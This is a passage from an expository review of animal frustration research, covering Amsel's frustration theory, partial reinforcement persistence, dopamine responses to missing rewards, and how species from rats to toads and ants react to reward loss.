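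Several emotions also involve negative errors. A cancelled train, a poor exam result and the news that a close friend is moving abroad can all be worse than expected, but people would more naturally call the exam result disappointing and the friend's news sad. The same ambiguity arises in research on rats. *Reward and punisher experience alter rodent decision-making in a judgement bias task* calls the response to a smaller food reward "disappointment-like". It seems largely right to reply that these emotions share a negative error and differ in something else, such as whether the person can still do anything about the obstacle, but this makes the error one ingredient of frustration among others.

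People also differ in how much the same error affects them. In Wang and colleagues' study, the moods of participants with more symptoms specific to depression responded less to prediction errors, including among patients (r = −0.22). Anxiety seemed to have the opposite effect in people without a diagnosis, but the effect was weak and did not appear in patients. In the Posner task, weaker midfrontal theta was linked to greater frustration, a sharper dissociation that would be hard to reconcile with negative prediction error being the core of frustration if theta measured only that error. But theta also increases when a task demands more cognitive control, so the result may mean that people who kept control of the task were less frustrated by it.

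Prediction error alone doesn't explain why people often become more frustrated as failures accumulate. The error shrinks as the expectation falls, so the fifth small reward should be less frustrating than the first. A running average of errors partly explains the buildup. In the worked example, the error is largest at the first small reward, but mood is lowest after the second, and a slower average would delay the low point further. Mood still recovers, however, once the expectation has fallen to match the reward. Eldar and colleagues point out that if expectations are *not* revised downward, the same outcomes will keep producing negative surprises. Frustration that keeps building therefore requires a standard that failure doesn't lower, such as a deadline or a goal the person refuses to give up.

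## Amsel's theory of vigour and persistence after nonreward

Rats can run faster just after an expected meal fails to appear, and rats that have had many such failures in training keep running longer once the food stops for good. A learner that lowers its estimate of reward after every disappointment should instead try less hard each time. Abram Amsel, a psychologist who worked on the problem for four decades, proposed that frustration at first energises an animal, which then learns to expect frustration and can learn to keep going in spite of it.

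### The double runway

In *The Origin of the "Frustration Effect"*, Amsel recalls that he was trying to fill a gap in Clark Hull's theory of extinction. Hull thought that animals stop responding when rewards stop because of two kinds of inhibition. Reactive inhibition resembles fatigue and fades with rest, while conditioned inhibition is a learned tendency not to respond. In 1951 Amsel proposed anticipated frustration as a third factor, but a leading journal rejected the paper. Anticipated frustration would have to be the learned form of a more basic reaction, so he needed to show that this reaction existed and find a way to measure it.

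Amsel and an undergraduate, Jacqueline Roussel, published the experiment in 1952. They joined two runways end to end, with a goal box containing food at the end of each, and had hungry rats run down one and then the other. Once the rats had learned to expect food in both boxes, they left the first box empty on a random half of the trials. The second box always held food. The rats ran down the second runway faster when they had just found the first box empty than when they had just eaten there. Psychologists call this difference the frustration effect.

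Amsel explained the faster running with Hull's concept of drive, a motivational state that energises whatever an animal is already inclined to do. Hunger is a drive, and on Amsel's account the empty box adds a second one, which he called primary frustration. It is unlearned and aversive, and it doesn't determine where the rat goes. The rat was already about to run to the second box, so the added drive makes it run there faster.

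If this is right, the effect should grow with the rat's expectation of food. Stimmel and Adams, in *The magnitude of the frustration effect*, compared rats that had found food in the first box 35 times with rats that had found it 75 times. When the food stopped, the rats rewarded 75 times sped up more in the second alley. In 1965 Amsel and Ward made the empty box predictable by using one signal in the first alley for food and another for no food. Early in training the rats ran slowly and showed no frustration effect. The effect appeared once they were running quickly toward both signals. As they learned to slow down for the signal that meant no food, it shrank and then disappeared.

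Other results fit the theory less well. McHose and Meyer (1969), in *Frustration effect as a function of training magnitude in a within-S design*, also trained rats with two signals and then gave them trials without food after each. An empty box should be more frustrating after the signal for food. But two groups ran the second alley equally fast after both signals, and a third ran faster after the signal that had never been paired with food.

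### Does food slow the rat down?

Amsel and Roussel compared running after an empty box with running after a meal, so a difference could arise because the empty box speeds the rat up or because the meal slows it down. In 1957 Seward and colleagues suggested that a small meal slows a rat by briefly reducing its hunger. If so, the empty box would have no effect on the rat's speed.

Allan Wagner tried to settle the matter in 1959 by adding control rats that never received food in the first box. They had no reason to expect any, so they should have been neither frustrated nor full. Rats that sometimes found food there ran faster than the controls after an empty box, and at about the same speed as the controls after a meal. This looks like good evidence that omitting food speeds rats up, but later experimenters have not always obtained the same result, and *Temporal Effects of Reinforcement* (Staddon,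 1970) gives reasons to doubt the comparison. For example, rats that never find food in the first box run more slowly down the first alley, so the two groups already behave differently when they reach the box.

Staddon's own explanation is that food acts as a signal to pause. On a fixed-interval schedule, in which an animal can earn food only after a set time has passed since the last delivery, animals learn to pause after eating and then respond faster and faster. If the experimenter omits the food, that signal is missing and the animal responds more. A brief blackout in place of the food somewhat resembles it, so it produces a shorter pause than food does. On this view, the omission has a weaker form of whatever effect food has in that situation, and no energising effect of its own.

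This leads to the unusual prediction that if food were a signal to respond quickly, omitting it should make the animal respond less. Staddon tested this with five pigeons. For the first minute after each delivery of food, the birds could earn more food by pecking a key. After that, they could earn it only by not pecking for at least ten seconds. They learned to peck quickly after eating and then slow down. Staddon then replaced some deliveries with blackouts. When the missing food was a reward for not pecking, the birds made about 36 pecks a minute after the blackout and 71 after food. In a second test, the figures were about 13 and 69.

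Staddon points out that the birds pecked more after the blackout than just before it. This rules out the explanation that the blackout energised what they were doing at the time, which was not pecking. His result shows that omitting food does not always invigorate behaviour and that the after-effects of food can produce what looks like frustration. But it doesn't show that these after-effects produce the whole effect in rats, and later tests suggest that pigeons may lack the energising reaction altogether.

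### Varying the interval

Both explanations involve a temporary effect, so lengthening the delay before the next opportunity to respond should distinguish them. If omission speeds the rat up, responding after an omission should slow to normal as the delay increases, whereas if food slows the rat down, responding after food should speed up to normal.

Stout, Boughner and Papini (2003), in *Reexamining the frustration effect in rats*, used a lever instead of runways. A first period of lever-pressing ended with a food pellet half the time, at random. The lever then withdrew and came back for a second period, which always ended with food. The researchers counted presses in the first five seconds after the lever came back. With a two-second gap, eight rats pressed 39 times a minute after no pellet and 20 times a minute after a pellet. With a 20-second gap, both rates were 31.

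If 31 is the normal rate, about 8 of the 19 presses separating the two conditions came from the rats speeding up after an omission, and about 11 from their slowing down after food. With so few rats, only the change after omissions was statistically significant. In a further experiment with 20 rats, only the change after food was significant.

That experiment also varied the time between trials. When trials were about 45 seconds apart, pressing after food was back to normal once the gap reached four seconds, but the rats still pressed more after omissions at gaps of four and eight seconds. Slowing after food therefore can't explain the difference at those gaps. When trials were only two seconds apart, pressing after omissions did not change with the gap, which suggests that the frustration effect in that group came entirely from slowing after food. Stout and colleagues propose that a recent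 meal leaves a trace that makes the next omission less frustrating. The evidence that the groups differed is weaker, because the change after omissions was not significant in the 45-second group either.

Experiments that change the rat's expectation but not the amount of food support the same conclusion. In an earlier experiment by Stout, two groups received food on half their trials, but only one group had a light that signalled which trials these were. After an omission, the rats without the light pressed about two-thirds faster than the rats with it. Both groups got food equally often, so a difference in hunger is unlikely to explain this. Green and colleagues add evidence that the reaction involves stress. Rats that have learned that a lever signals food respond more vigorously in the first session without food, and removing their adrenal glands, which produce stress hormones, eliminates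 the increase.

Unexpected omission of food, then, probably invigorates rats under some conditions. But most published experiments compared responding after omission only with responding after food, so the size of the frustration effect in those experiments is a poor measure of how frustrated the rats were.

### Why unreliable rewards produce persistence

In the partial reinforcement extinction effect, rats that found food at the end of a runway on a random half of trials usually keep running for longer after the food stops than rats that found it on every trial.

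The effect is hard to explain if the rat tracks only average reward. Suppose a reward counts as 1 and the rat uses the same error-correcting rule as before, moving its estimate a fifth of the way toward each outcome. After long training, the estimate is 1 with reliable food and about 0.5 with food half the time. In extinction, each empty box lowers the estimate by a fifth. If the rat quits when its estimate drops below 0.1, the reliably rewarded rat quits after 11 trials and the other after 8, because the first rat's estimate takes about three trials to fall to 0.5.

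Changing the learning rate alters how many trials the rats take to quit, but not which quits first. Doubling the size of the unreliable reward would make the two averages equal, so the rats should quit at about the same time. A partially rewarded rat that persists longer must have learned something that its average reward doesn't capture.

Two related findings are just as hard to reconcile with the idea that reward simply strengthens a response. According to the university course chapter *Resistance to Extinction*, animals rewarded every time quit sooner when the rewards stop if those rewards were larger, and there is evidence that more rewarded trials have the same effect. Amsel's theory explains this by proposing that larger or more numerous rewards create a stronger expectation, so their absence causes more frustration.

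### From disappointment to persistence

Amsel's explanation of the partial reinforcement extinction effect has four stages. In the first, the rat finds food often enough to expect it. Without this expectation, an empty box is merely nonreward, and the later stages do not follow.

Once the rat expects food, an empty box produces primary frustration, a short-lived reaction that the double runway was designed to measure.

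In the third stage the rat learns to anticipate frustration. The sight and feel of the runway regularly come before frustration, so by Pavlovian learning they begin to evoke a weaker version of it before the rat reaches the goal box. Amsel modelled this on Hull's idea that cues on the way to food evoke small fragments of the eating response. He treated anticipatory frustration as an internal response that the rat can sense and that can therefore serve as a cue for further behaviour. At first it is a cue to stop or turn back, but the runway still evokes an expectation of food as well, so the rat has conflicting tendencies to approach and avoid the goal.

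The last stage, counterconditioning, resolves the conflict. On some trials the rat anticipates frustration, runs anyway and finds food. After enough of these trials, anticipatory frustration becomes a cue to keep going instead of making the rat hesitate. Green and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which Ivan Pavlov repeatedly gave dogs a shock followed by food. Eventually the dogs responded to the shock by salivating instead of pulling their legs away.

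A rat that has always found food reaches only the first stage during training. It first experiences frustration in extinction, when no food ever follows, so it learns to anticipate frustration but never learns to keep running despite it. A partially rewarded rat has been through all four stages before extinction begins.

A toy version of the theory, with invented weights, shows how this can reverse the order in the earlier example. Let E be the rat's expectation of food and F its anticipatory frustration. E changes as before. F moves a fifth of the way toward the frustration produced on each trial, which equals E if the box is empty and zero if it contains food. Before counterconditioning, the rat's tendency to run is

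E − F

and after it the tendency is

E + F

The reliably rewarded rat enters extinction with E = 1 and F = 0. Over the next four trials its tendency to run falls to 0.60, 0.32, 0.13 and 0, so it quits after 4 trials, not 11. The partially rewarded rat starts with E at about 0.5 and F at about 0.25, and its tendency to run stays above 0.1 until the fifteenth trial. If training had only taught it to ignore F, it would quit after 8 trials, which is still later than the reliably rewarded rat.

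The theory also predicts that persistence will not develop if counterconditioning fails. According to *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD*, Amsel predicted that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder would not become persistent when rewards are intermittent, because they do not develop a tolerance for frustration.

In *Frustration Theory* (1992), Amsel makes the doubtful claim that anticipatory frustration is permanent once an animal has learned it, at least for that situation. Bitterman (1994), in *Amsel's analysis of reward-schedule effects*, objects that permanence makes it hard to explain why negative contrast goes away. After a reward shrinks, the rat comes to expect the smaller one, and primary frustration stops. But if the learned anticipation of frustration never weakened, the contrast should never end. Helen and John Daly's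 mathematical version of the theory (1982) avoids the problem by letting learned associations weaken. It combines Amsel's ideas with a standard error-correcting rule, and the Dalys applied it to more than 30 learning situations.

### Remembering failure and noticing a change

E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory explains persistence by memory, without needing an aversive state. If a rat finds the box empty on one trial and full on the next, it still remembers the empty box when it starts the second run, and then gets food for running. The memory of nonreward therefore becomes a cue for running. In extinction, every trial after the first begins with such a memory. This memory prompts the partially rewarded rat to run, but it is unfamiliar to a rat that has always found food.

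Capaldi's account resembles Amsel's counterconditioning, since in both theories the rat gets food for running in the presence of an aftereffect of failure. For Amsel this is an unpleasant anticipation that the runway evokes, while for Capaldi it is a memory of the preceding trial, so the order of trials matters. The rat learns to persist when a full box follows an empty one, but not when the order is reversed. A rat that has found food after three failures in a row should also persist longer than one that has never failed more than once in a row.

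There is good evidence that animals use memories in this way. When rewarded and unrewarded trials strictly alternate, rats learn to run quickly on the trials with food and slowly on the others. The runway looks the same each time, so the only useful cue is the outcome of the previous trial. Bitterman also describes an experiment with two groups of pigeons in which pecking a coloured key sometimes produced food and sometimes didn't. For the first group the rule changed only between sessions, while for the second it could also change halfway through. In sessions when pecking never produced food, the second group persisted far longer. Those birds had sometimes earned food after a run of failures in the same session, whereas the first group never got food in a session that had started without it.

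Experiments on trial spacing provide evidence for both theories. A rat is more likely to remember the last outcome if trials follow each other quickly. Bitterman reports that rats trained with small rewards show the partial reinforcement extinction effect when trials are close together but not when they are far apart. Nonreward should cause little frustration when rewards are small, so memory is the likely cause. But rats can also become persistent when trials are far apart, and Bitterman attributes this to frustration because he thinks the after-effects of the last trial would have faded. He concludes that the two theories are complementary. That conclusion depends on how long the memory lasts. If being back in the runway can remind a rat of what it found there the day before, results from widely spaced trials don't rule out Capaldi's explanation.

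A third explanation is that partially rewarded animals take longer to notice that anything has changed. One empty box is strong evidence of a change if food used to come every time, but two or three in a row are not unusual if it came half the time.

A failure is certain under extinction but has a probability of one half under 50% reward, so each empty box doubles the odds that the food has stopped. Seven in a row multiply the odds by 128. For an animal that used to find food 99% of the time, a single empty box multiplies them by 100. An animal that weighed the evidence this way would need seven failures after partial reward to be about as sure as after one failure following nearly perfect reward. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a reinforcement-learning program that works on a similar principle. It uses the time since the last reward to infer which situation it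 is in, and it shows the partial reinforcement extinction effect without any equivalent of frustration.

But difficulty in noticing the change can't be the whole explanation. Experimenters have given partially rewarded animals food on every trial for a while before stopping it. These animals should then notice the change as easily as animals that have always found food, yet they can still persist for longer. Amsel also took this result as evidence against theories based on carryover from one trial to the next. Bitterman replies that a rat that once learned to run when it remembered a failure could still have that habit when failures return.

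### Persistence that carries over to new tasks

Amsel's theory predicts that persistence learned in one task should transfer to others. The cue for continuing is the animal's own anticipation of frustration, which should feel much the same in a runway as at a lever. A rat that has learned to keep going despite this anticipation should do so wherever frustration occurs.

*Coping with Frustration* (Glueck, 2015) presents a 1964 experiment by Ross as evidence for this. Rats first received partial reward. They then learned a different response in a different apparatus and motivational state, this time with a reward on every trial. When the rewards stopped, they persisted longer than rats without the earlier partial-reward training. Because the apparatus, response and motivational state had all changed, it is hard to argue that the rats persisted because they had failed to notice the end of a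 familiar schedule.

Green and colleagues describe a test that varied how much opportunity rats had for counterconditioning. The experimenters switched all the rats to a weaker sugar solution. Some rats had a single session with it, while others continued until their drinking had fully recovered. The experimenters then reduced a food reward in a runway. The rats that had fully recovered showed no negative contrast there, unlike those that had a single session. The recovery itself therefore seems to matter, because one session should have given some protection if experiencing a reduction were enough.

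These results also count against an explanation by Leon Festinger, who applied his theory of cognitive dissonance to rats. Amsel (1983) recounts in *This Week's Citation Classic* that Festinger thought rats "come to love that for which they have suffered." On this account, a rat that keeps running to a box where it has to wait without food comes to find something about the box attractive. But liking a particular box shouldn't help a rat persist in a different apparatus.

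Persistence does not always transfer between situations. Rick (2018) trained rats in a runway with either reliable or partial reward and then gave them food at intervals with free access to a running wheel. If persistence had transferred, the partially rewarded rats should have used the wheel much more, but the increase was only modest. In a second experiment, Rick tested transfer in the other direction, from intermittent food and a wheel to extinction in a runway, and found none.

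Amsel's theory also cannot easily explain differences in persistence within a single animal. An animal can learn to persist with a response that has been rewarded some of the time and still give up quickly on one that has always been rewarded. *Affective–associative two-process theory* notes that frustration theory doesn't account for this. The theory explains transfer by treating anticipatory frustration as a general cue for going on, but such a cue should make the animal persist with both responses. Capaldi's theory and the discrimination approach explain the difference more easily, since the animal can keep track of each response's history separately. But they explain the behaviour of Ross's rats less easily, unless the rats learned something as broad as "rewards often come back".

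Drug studies raise a further doubt about whether one mechanism underlies everything Amsel wanted to explain. Staddon cites experiments in which the sedative amobarbital abolished the effects of partial reward on learning and extinction but left the frustration effect intact. He considers this damaging because the theory's main attraction is that it unifies these effects. Amsel's defenders can reasonably reply that the frustration effect depends on primary frustration, while persistence depends on anticipating it, so a drug could block the anticipation without affecting the reaction itself. The result therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it does mean that finding one of the effects in an animal doesn't establish the other.

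### Dopamine cells that fire after an omission

The dips in dopamine after a missing reward would teach an animal to expect less, so they are unlikely to be the mechanism of persistence. But some dopamine cells become more active when an expected reward is missing. Ishino, Kamada and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward*, trained rats to push a lever forward to start a trial and then pull it back for sweetened water. In each trial, one of three odours signalled whether the chance of water was 100%, 50% or zero. After a trial without water, the rat could only push the lever again to start the next one.

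The researchers recorded from 36 confirmed dopamine cells. After an odour that was followed by water half the time, 16 cells fired more when the water came, as expected of cells that signal reward prediction error, and 15 fired more when it didn't. These omission-excited cells responded more strongly to an unexpected omission than to one the odour had predicted, so their response also depended on a comparison with expectation. They also peaked later, about 0.6 seconds after the omission, compared with 0.4 seconds for the dips in the other cells.

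When some of these cells fired more after an unexpected omission, the rat tended to push the lever sooner to start another trial. Ishino and colleagues then moved the rats to a task in which a cue was followed by water or nothing, regardless of what the rats did. Dopamine in the region that these cells supply still rose after omissions in the early sessions, but no longer did by the last ones. They conclude that the signal helps an animal cope actively with a missing reward.

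Ishino and colleagues tested whether the signal causes persistence by stopping the reward and using light to stimulate dopamine fibres in this region at each omission. The stimulated rats completed more trials than the controls in the early blocks of extinction, but not in the late ones. Green and colleagues describe the result as persistence even after complete extinction, which is a stronger claim than Ishino and colleagues made. The method couldn't target only the omission-excited cells. The light may also have stimulated fibres from ordinary prediction-error cells, and so may have partly replaced the missing reward.

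Green and colleagues suggest that the omission-excited cells contribute to counterconditioning. The cells' timing and their link to the next attempt are consistent with this. But nobody measured whether the omissions were aversive to the rats, and a signal to try again could support Capaldi's theory as well as Amsel's.

### What Amsel's theory requires

Amsel's theory applies only to a system that expects reward and reacts when the reward doesn't come. The reaction must be aversive and must energise whatever the system is already doing. Faster responses after failure than after success are weak evidence of this energising effect, because success may be slowing the system down. A better test compares its behaviour soon after a failure with its behaviour once the effects of success and failure have had time to fade.

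The system must also learn to anticipate the reaction from cues that come before the outcome, and this anticipation must influence its behaviour. The system does not need to remember any particular failure. Amsel (1994), in *Precis of Frustration Theory*, describes the learning as relatively reflexive and the memory as implicit.

Finally, experience must be able to change what the anticipation signals, so that a cue for stopping becomes a cue for going on. Persistence alone doesn't establish this, since a program that has learned that failures are common will also keep trying for a while. A more demanding test, based on Ross's design, would train the system with unreliable rewards on one task and reliable rewards on a very different one, then stop the rewards on the second task. If the system persisted longer than one that had only ever had reliable rewards, one would still have to check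 that it was relying on an anticipated aversive reaction and not on a general belief that rewards come back.

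## Which species show frustration effects

Most of the experiments behind Amsel's theory used rats, but many animals learn from reward without behaving as his rats did. In 1975 M. E. Bitterman, who ran similar experiments with fish, turtles, pigeons and rats, based an argument about evolution on this difference. He considered successive negative contrast, the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and rats' tendency to quit sooner in extinction after large rewards. According to Papini's *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates* (2014), Bitterman thought that a species shows either all of these effects or none. He inferred that the effects share a mechanism that fish lack and that evolved at some point in the lineage leading to mammals.

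### Learning by habit alone

The main alternative to expectancy is the old idea that reward strengthens a habit. The rule from the earlier example of partial reward, which moves an estimate a fifth of the way toward each outcome, can equally describe habit strength. As in that example, an animal that quits when the strength drops below 0.1 lasts 11 trials without food after reliable rewards of 1, and about 8 after partial ones. After reliable rewards of only 0.3, it lasts 5. If its reward shrinks, the habit weakens to the level of control animals that always got the smaller reward, but not below it.

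An animal that learns only by habit should therefore persist longer after large or reliable rewards, which is the opposite of what rats usually do. It should also never show contrast. Papini calls these outcomes "reversed" effects. He distinguishes them from null results, in which animals respond the same way to both rewards before and after the change and may not have noticed the difference. A reversed effect is more informative because the animals clearly distinguished the rewards and still didn't overreact to the loss.

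A reversed effect does not prove that an animal is acting from habit, however, because an animal that expected a reward of a certain size and calmly revised its expectation after each trial would produce the same results. A reversed effect therefore suggests that an animal lacks either the expectation or the reaction to its violation, but does not show which.

### What each species does

The table summarises the results that Papini reviews. A dash means that he gives no result.

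| Animal | Successive negative contrast | Partial reinforcement extinction effect, widely spaced trials | Quits sooner after large rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Yes, but usually not when working for sugar solution | Yes | Yes, when working for food pellets |
| Pigeon | Reversed | Yes in most experiments | Reversed |
| Quail | – | Yes | Reversed |
| Starling | Yes | – | – |
| Turtle | – | Reversed | – |
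| Toad | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |
| Goldfish | Reversed | Reversed | – |

Toads provide the best evidence for habit. They drink by absorbing water through the skin of their bellies, so experimenters can reward them with time in a dish of water at the end of a runway. In an experiment by Papini, Muzio and Segura, toads ran once a day for either 1,280 or 80 seconds in water. When the experimenters cut the longer time to 80 seconds, those toads slowed to the speed of the toads that had always received 80 seconds, but not below it. The amount of water they absorbed depended only on the current reward.

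*Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* reports experiments that changed the water's saltiness instead. Toads gain weight in pure water, stay about the same in a mildly salty (neutral) solution and lose weight in a very salty one. Seven toads ran for pure water for 12 days and then for the neutral solution. They adjusted gradually and showed no contrast effect. Papini notes that in a later experiment, where the new solutions were slightly more attractive than the neutral one, the shifted toads' drinking behaviour fell a little below the controls' on average. The difference was not significant, but it is a reason to keep testing.

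Pigeons also adjust to a smaller reward without contrast. Papini had them peck a key ten times, once a day, for either 15 pellets or one. They learned faster for 15, but when he cut the reward to one pellet, their pecking fell only to the usual level for one pellet. Goldfish adjusted gradually or not at all, even though they had responded differently to large and small rewards before the change.

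Starlings are an exception among birds. Freidin, Cuello and Kacelnik let them find mealworms in one of three cups on 15 trials, at least 90 minutes apart, and then put turkey crumbs in all three. These birds ate fewer crumbs than controls that had always been given crumbs, and moved between the cups more. But they probed the old mealworm cup about as much as the controls did. Papini suggests that eating may be a more sensitive measure than working for food, as it is in rats given sugar solutions, and the pigeon experiments measured only work.

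### When the effects come apart

Thomas and Papini (2003) tested two of the extinction effects in a single experiment, in which pigeons ran down a runway once a day. One group found five grams of grain on half of its 48 trials. Two other groups always found five grams, one matched to the first group for number of trials and the other for number of rewards. A fourth group always found one gram. Over 20 trials without food, the partially rewarded birds hardly slowed down and kept running longer than both matched groups, much as rats would. But among the birds that had always found food, those used to five grams persisted longer than those used to one gram, as expected if larger rewards build a stronger habit.

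Quail show the same combination. They persist longer after partial food reward, but in another experiment, males that had run to a goal box with eight females kept running longer in extinction than males that had run to a box with one female. These results contradict Bitterman's claim that the effects occur together. If persistence after partial reward always came from anticipated frustration, losing a larger reward should also have been more frustrating, and the birds should have quit sooner.

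The time between trials also matters. Goldfish and turtles show the partial reinforcement extinction effect when trials are close together, but the effect reverses when they are far apart. Toads show the effect with 15 seconds between trials and the reverse with 300 seconds. A lingering trace of the last outcome could explain this, similar to Capaldi's theory. Couvillon tested this idea in goldfish by inserting other trials between the relevant ones, which should disrupt the trace. The effect reversed. The same procedure did not eliminate the effect in pigeons, so goldfish and pigeons seem to persist for different reasons, although their behaviour in the basic experiment looks the same.

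Habit may not fully explain the toads' results either. Partially rewarded toads get half as many rewards, spread further apart in time. Other toads that were rewarded on every trial, with trials spaced to match those rewards, quit about as soon as the partially rewarded ones. They had never found an empty dish in training, so unrewarded trials can't have weakened their habit. In another experiment, toads tested 1 to 64 days after their last training trial persisted less the longer the wait. Forgetting therefore seems to contribute to the reversed effect.

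Studies of brain damage give some independent support for a difference in mechanism between rats and toads. Rats with damage to the hippocampus persist for longer than normal after reliable reward, but for less time than normal after partial reward with widely spaced trials. Toads with damage to the medial pallium, which may correspond to the hippocampus, persist for longer than normal after both. This suggests that reliable and partial rewards engage different processes in rats but the same process in toads.

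### Does a missing effect mean a missing capacity?

Rats themselves give the strongest reason for caution. They show contrast when they drink sugar solutions but usually not when they run for them, and nobody concludes from this that they lack expectations. Papini suggests that rats may be bad at anticipating how sweet a solution will be before they taste it. He proposes a test in which one group of rats gets strong, weak and strong solutions in turn, and another gets strong, weak and weak. If rats can anticipate sweetness, the first group should run faster on the second trial, since a strong solution comes next.

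Published results for mice conflict, even though mice are close relatives of rats. Daniel (2025), in *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, tried the standard rat procedure on 64 male mice. Each mouse had five minutes a day with a 32%, 16%, 4% or 2% sugar solution. After ten days, the mice on the 32% and 16% solutions were switched to 4% or 2%. The groups differed significantly on only two of the next ten days, and on those days the switched mice spent *more* time drinking than the controls.

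Daniel thinks this fits a simple strengthening of habits. But before the switch, the mice had spent about as long drinking each solution overall, although they took to the stronger ones faster. The experiment is therefore close to a null result in Papini's sense, since switching to a weaker solution is a small loss for a mouse that hardly prefers the stronger one. Daniel points out that sugar intake peaks at a concentration of around 10% in many strains of mice. A 32% solution may be too sweet for them, and they may drink too little of a weak one for a downshift to suppress their drinking.

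*Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions*, the 2020 study of mice handled by the tail or in a tunnel, had the same problem. Its mice drank more of the 4% solution than of the 32%, so the experimenters relied on the size of lick clusters, which were larger for 32%. Daniel accepts that habit strengthening cannot explain the contrast they found, but objects that averaging the eight sessions after the switch into two blocks of four made a false positive more likely.

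Averaging several sessions from the same mouse is a common way to reduce noise and isn't a mistake in itself, but the follow-up tests seem to have counted sessions from one mouse as if they came from different mice, which exaggerates the certainty of the results. Each test compared two groups of eight mice, which allows at most 14 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left for estimating the noise), but the study reports between 50 and 62. The main test for contrast used a mixed model, which can allow for repeated measurements, so the evidence that contrast occurred is better than the evidence that it lasted longer in tail-handled mice.

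Daniel's failure doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because he measured time spent drinking rather than lick clusters. Other evidence from mice is limited. In 2000 Mustaca, Bentosela and Papini found that mice drank less than controls after a downshift, but the researchers had to leave the bottles in place for one to three hours, and the effect lasted only one session. Another published report of contrast did not compare the shifted mice with unshifted controls. Daniel also knows of at least three unpublished failed attempts.

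Mice seem to show frustration effects in a newer procedure that Daniel describes. Thirsty mice run back and forth between two water ports. When the water becomes unreliable, they run faster than mice that still get it every time, and they are more aggressive in tests immediately afterwards. The difference in running might arise partly because drinking slows mice down, as Staddon argued about food, but this wouldn't readily explain the aggression.

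### Dogs, calves and other mammals

Two species of South American opossum show contrast when they drink sugar solutions. The effect grew over four successive downshifts, whereas in rats it stays about the same. Human babies about three months old, who could move a mobile by kicking, kicked more and cried when experimenters reduced the mobile from ten pieces to two.

Results with dogs are mixed. In a 2009 experiment by Bentosela and colleagues, dogs given ordinary dog pellets after dried liver refused food more often than controls, moved away from the experimenter and gazed less. The 18 pet dogs that foraged from boards reacted only by switching between boards more often. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* found no link between this switching and the dogs' fear of a strange moving object, although more anxious strains of rat tend to show stronger contrast. It also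 cites experiments in which dogs worked harder for better food but did not overreact when the food got worse. Dogs may react less strongly than rats, or their reaction may depend on whether a person is withholding the food.

Suchon, Weary and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *Effects of access to a well-resourced environment on dairy calf cognition*, trained 24 calves to approach a bottle holding half a litre of milk, three times a day for three days. They then cut the milk to a tenth of a litre. After that, the calves approached more slowly from one trial to the next within each day, whether or not they had regular access to a larger pen with other calves and things to explore. Suchon and colleagues interpret the slowing as a frustration-like response. But they had no group that received the small reward throughout, so the calves may have just been adjusting to less milk. The calves with access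 to the larger pen had also slowed across trials on the last day before the cut.

### Bees and ants

Contrast effects in insects pose a problem for any theory that ties contrast to the brains of mammals. Wendt, Strunk and colleagues (2019), in *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants*, describe Bitterman's finding that honey bees interrupted feeding after a switch to a poorer feeder, but not after a switch to a better one. Wendt and colleagues then tested 829 ants. Each ant visited a drop of sugar solution twice, at one of 12 concentrations, and on the third visit every ant found the same medium concentration. Ants used to the two strongest solutions were more likely than the controls to break off drinking or refuse the drop, while ants used to the weakest accepted it more readily.

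Wendt and colleagues tested whether a medium solution just tasted weaker to ants after a strong one. They used scents on the runway to signal which concentration lay ahead, and they attribute the contrast to expectation, not taste. The explanation is less settled for bees. *Honey Bee Foraging Decisions Are Shaped by Floral Trait Distinctiveness* found that bees reacted more strongly to a loss of reward than to an equal gain, but notes that other researchers have explained contrast in bees as a sensory effect.

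*Does an Insect's Unconditioned Response to Sucrose Reveal Expectations of Reward?* reports that bees whose rewards had grown during training extended their tongues sooner and for longer in a later test than bees whose rewards had shrunk or stayed the same. Neither the size of the last reward nor the total amount explains this, so the bees probably retained something about the direction of change. A simple habit shouldn't store that information, but the result doesn't show that bees find a shrinking reward unpleasant.

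### Why one sign is not enough

Pigeons attack other pigeons when food stops coming, and chickens become aggressive when they can see food but can't reach it. Pigeons also learn to switch off a light that signals no food. Both species would qualify if aggression and escape were enough to establish frustration, but pigeons don't peck faster after an unexpected omission, whereas rats in similar experiments press faster. Aggression is also an inconsistent sign in rats, since one experiment found that they became less aggressive after a surprising loss. Papini knew of no comparable evidence from fish, amphibians or reptiles, so a goldfish that shows no contrast might still react to missing food in other ways.

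Similar behaviour can also depend on different brain chemistry. The anti-anxiety drug chlordiazepoxide eliminates the partial reinforcement extinction effect in rats but only delays it in pigeons. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine, has no detectable influence on the effect in rats but eliminates it in pigeons. The two species may have evolved persistence separately. After a downshift in reward, a rat's behaviour also seems to depend on the ratio of the new reward to the old one, while a pigeon's pecking seems to depend on the absolute size of the old reward.

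Papini concludes that no single theory of learning accounts for all these results. He suggests that all vertebrates may be able to use traces of the last trial, and that an emotional memory of loss may be unique to mammals. This claim is weaker than Bitterman's, and it still does not explain why the pigeons persisted when trials were widely spaced. If the contrast in ants and bees is genuine, a similar effect must also have evolved outside the vertebrates, perhaps through a different mechanism.

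The evidence for a simpler kind of learning is stronger. Toads learn to run to water, to choose the correct arm of a maze and to change their choice when the water moves, and they stop running when the water is gone. A habit that strengthens with reward and weakens without it can explain all of this, so learning from reward is not by itself evidence that a system can be frustrated.

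## Brain systems and drugs shared by frustration and physical pain

Animals learn to fear a signal that regularly comes before pain. In Amsel's theory, they learn to anticipate frustration in the same way, from signals that come before a disappointment. In the 1980s the psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed the fear = frustration hypothesis, that these two learned states share a brain mechanism. Papini, Wood and colleagues (2006), in *Reward Loss as Psychological Pain*, extend the idea to the unlearned reactions, proposing that primary frustration and physical pain also depend on similar mechanisms.

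The proposal concerns only the unpleasantness of pain, because finding an empty dish does not injure the animal. Unpleasantness can be separated from the rest of pain. Surgeons have treated severe chronic pain by damaging part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner side of the frontal lobes. Patients report that they still feel the pain but it no longer bothers them.

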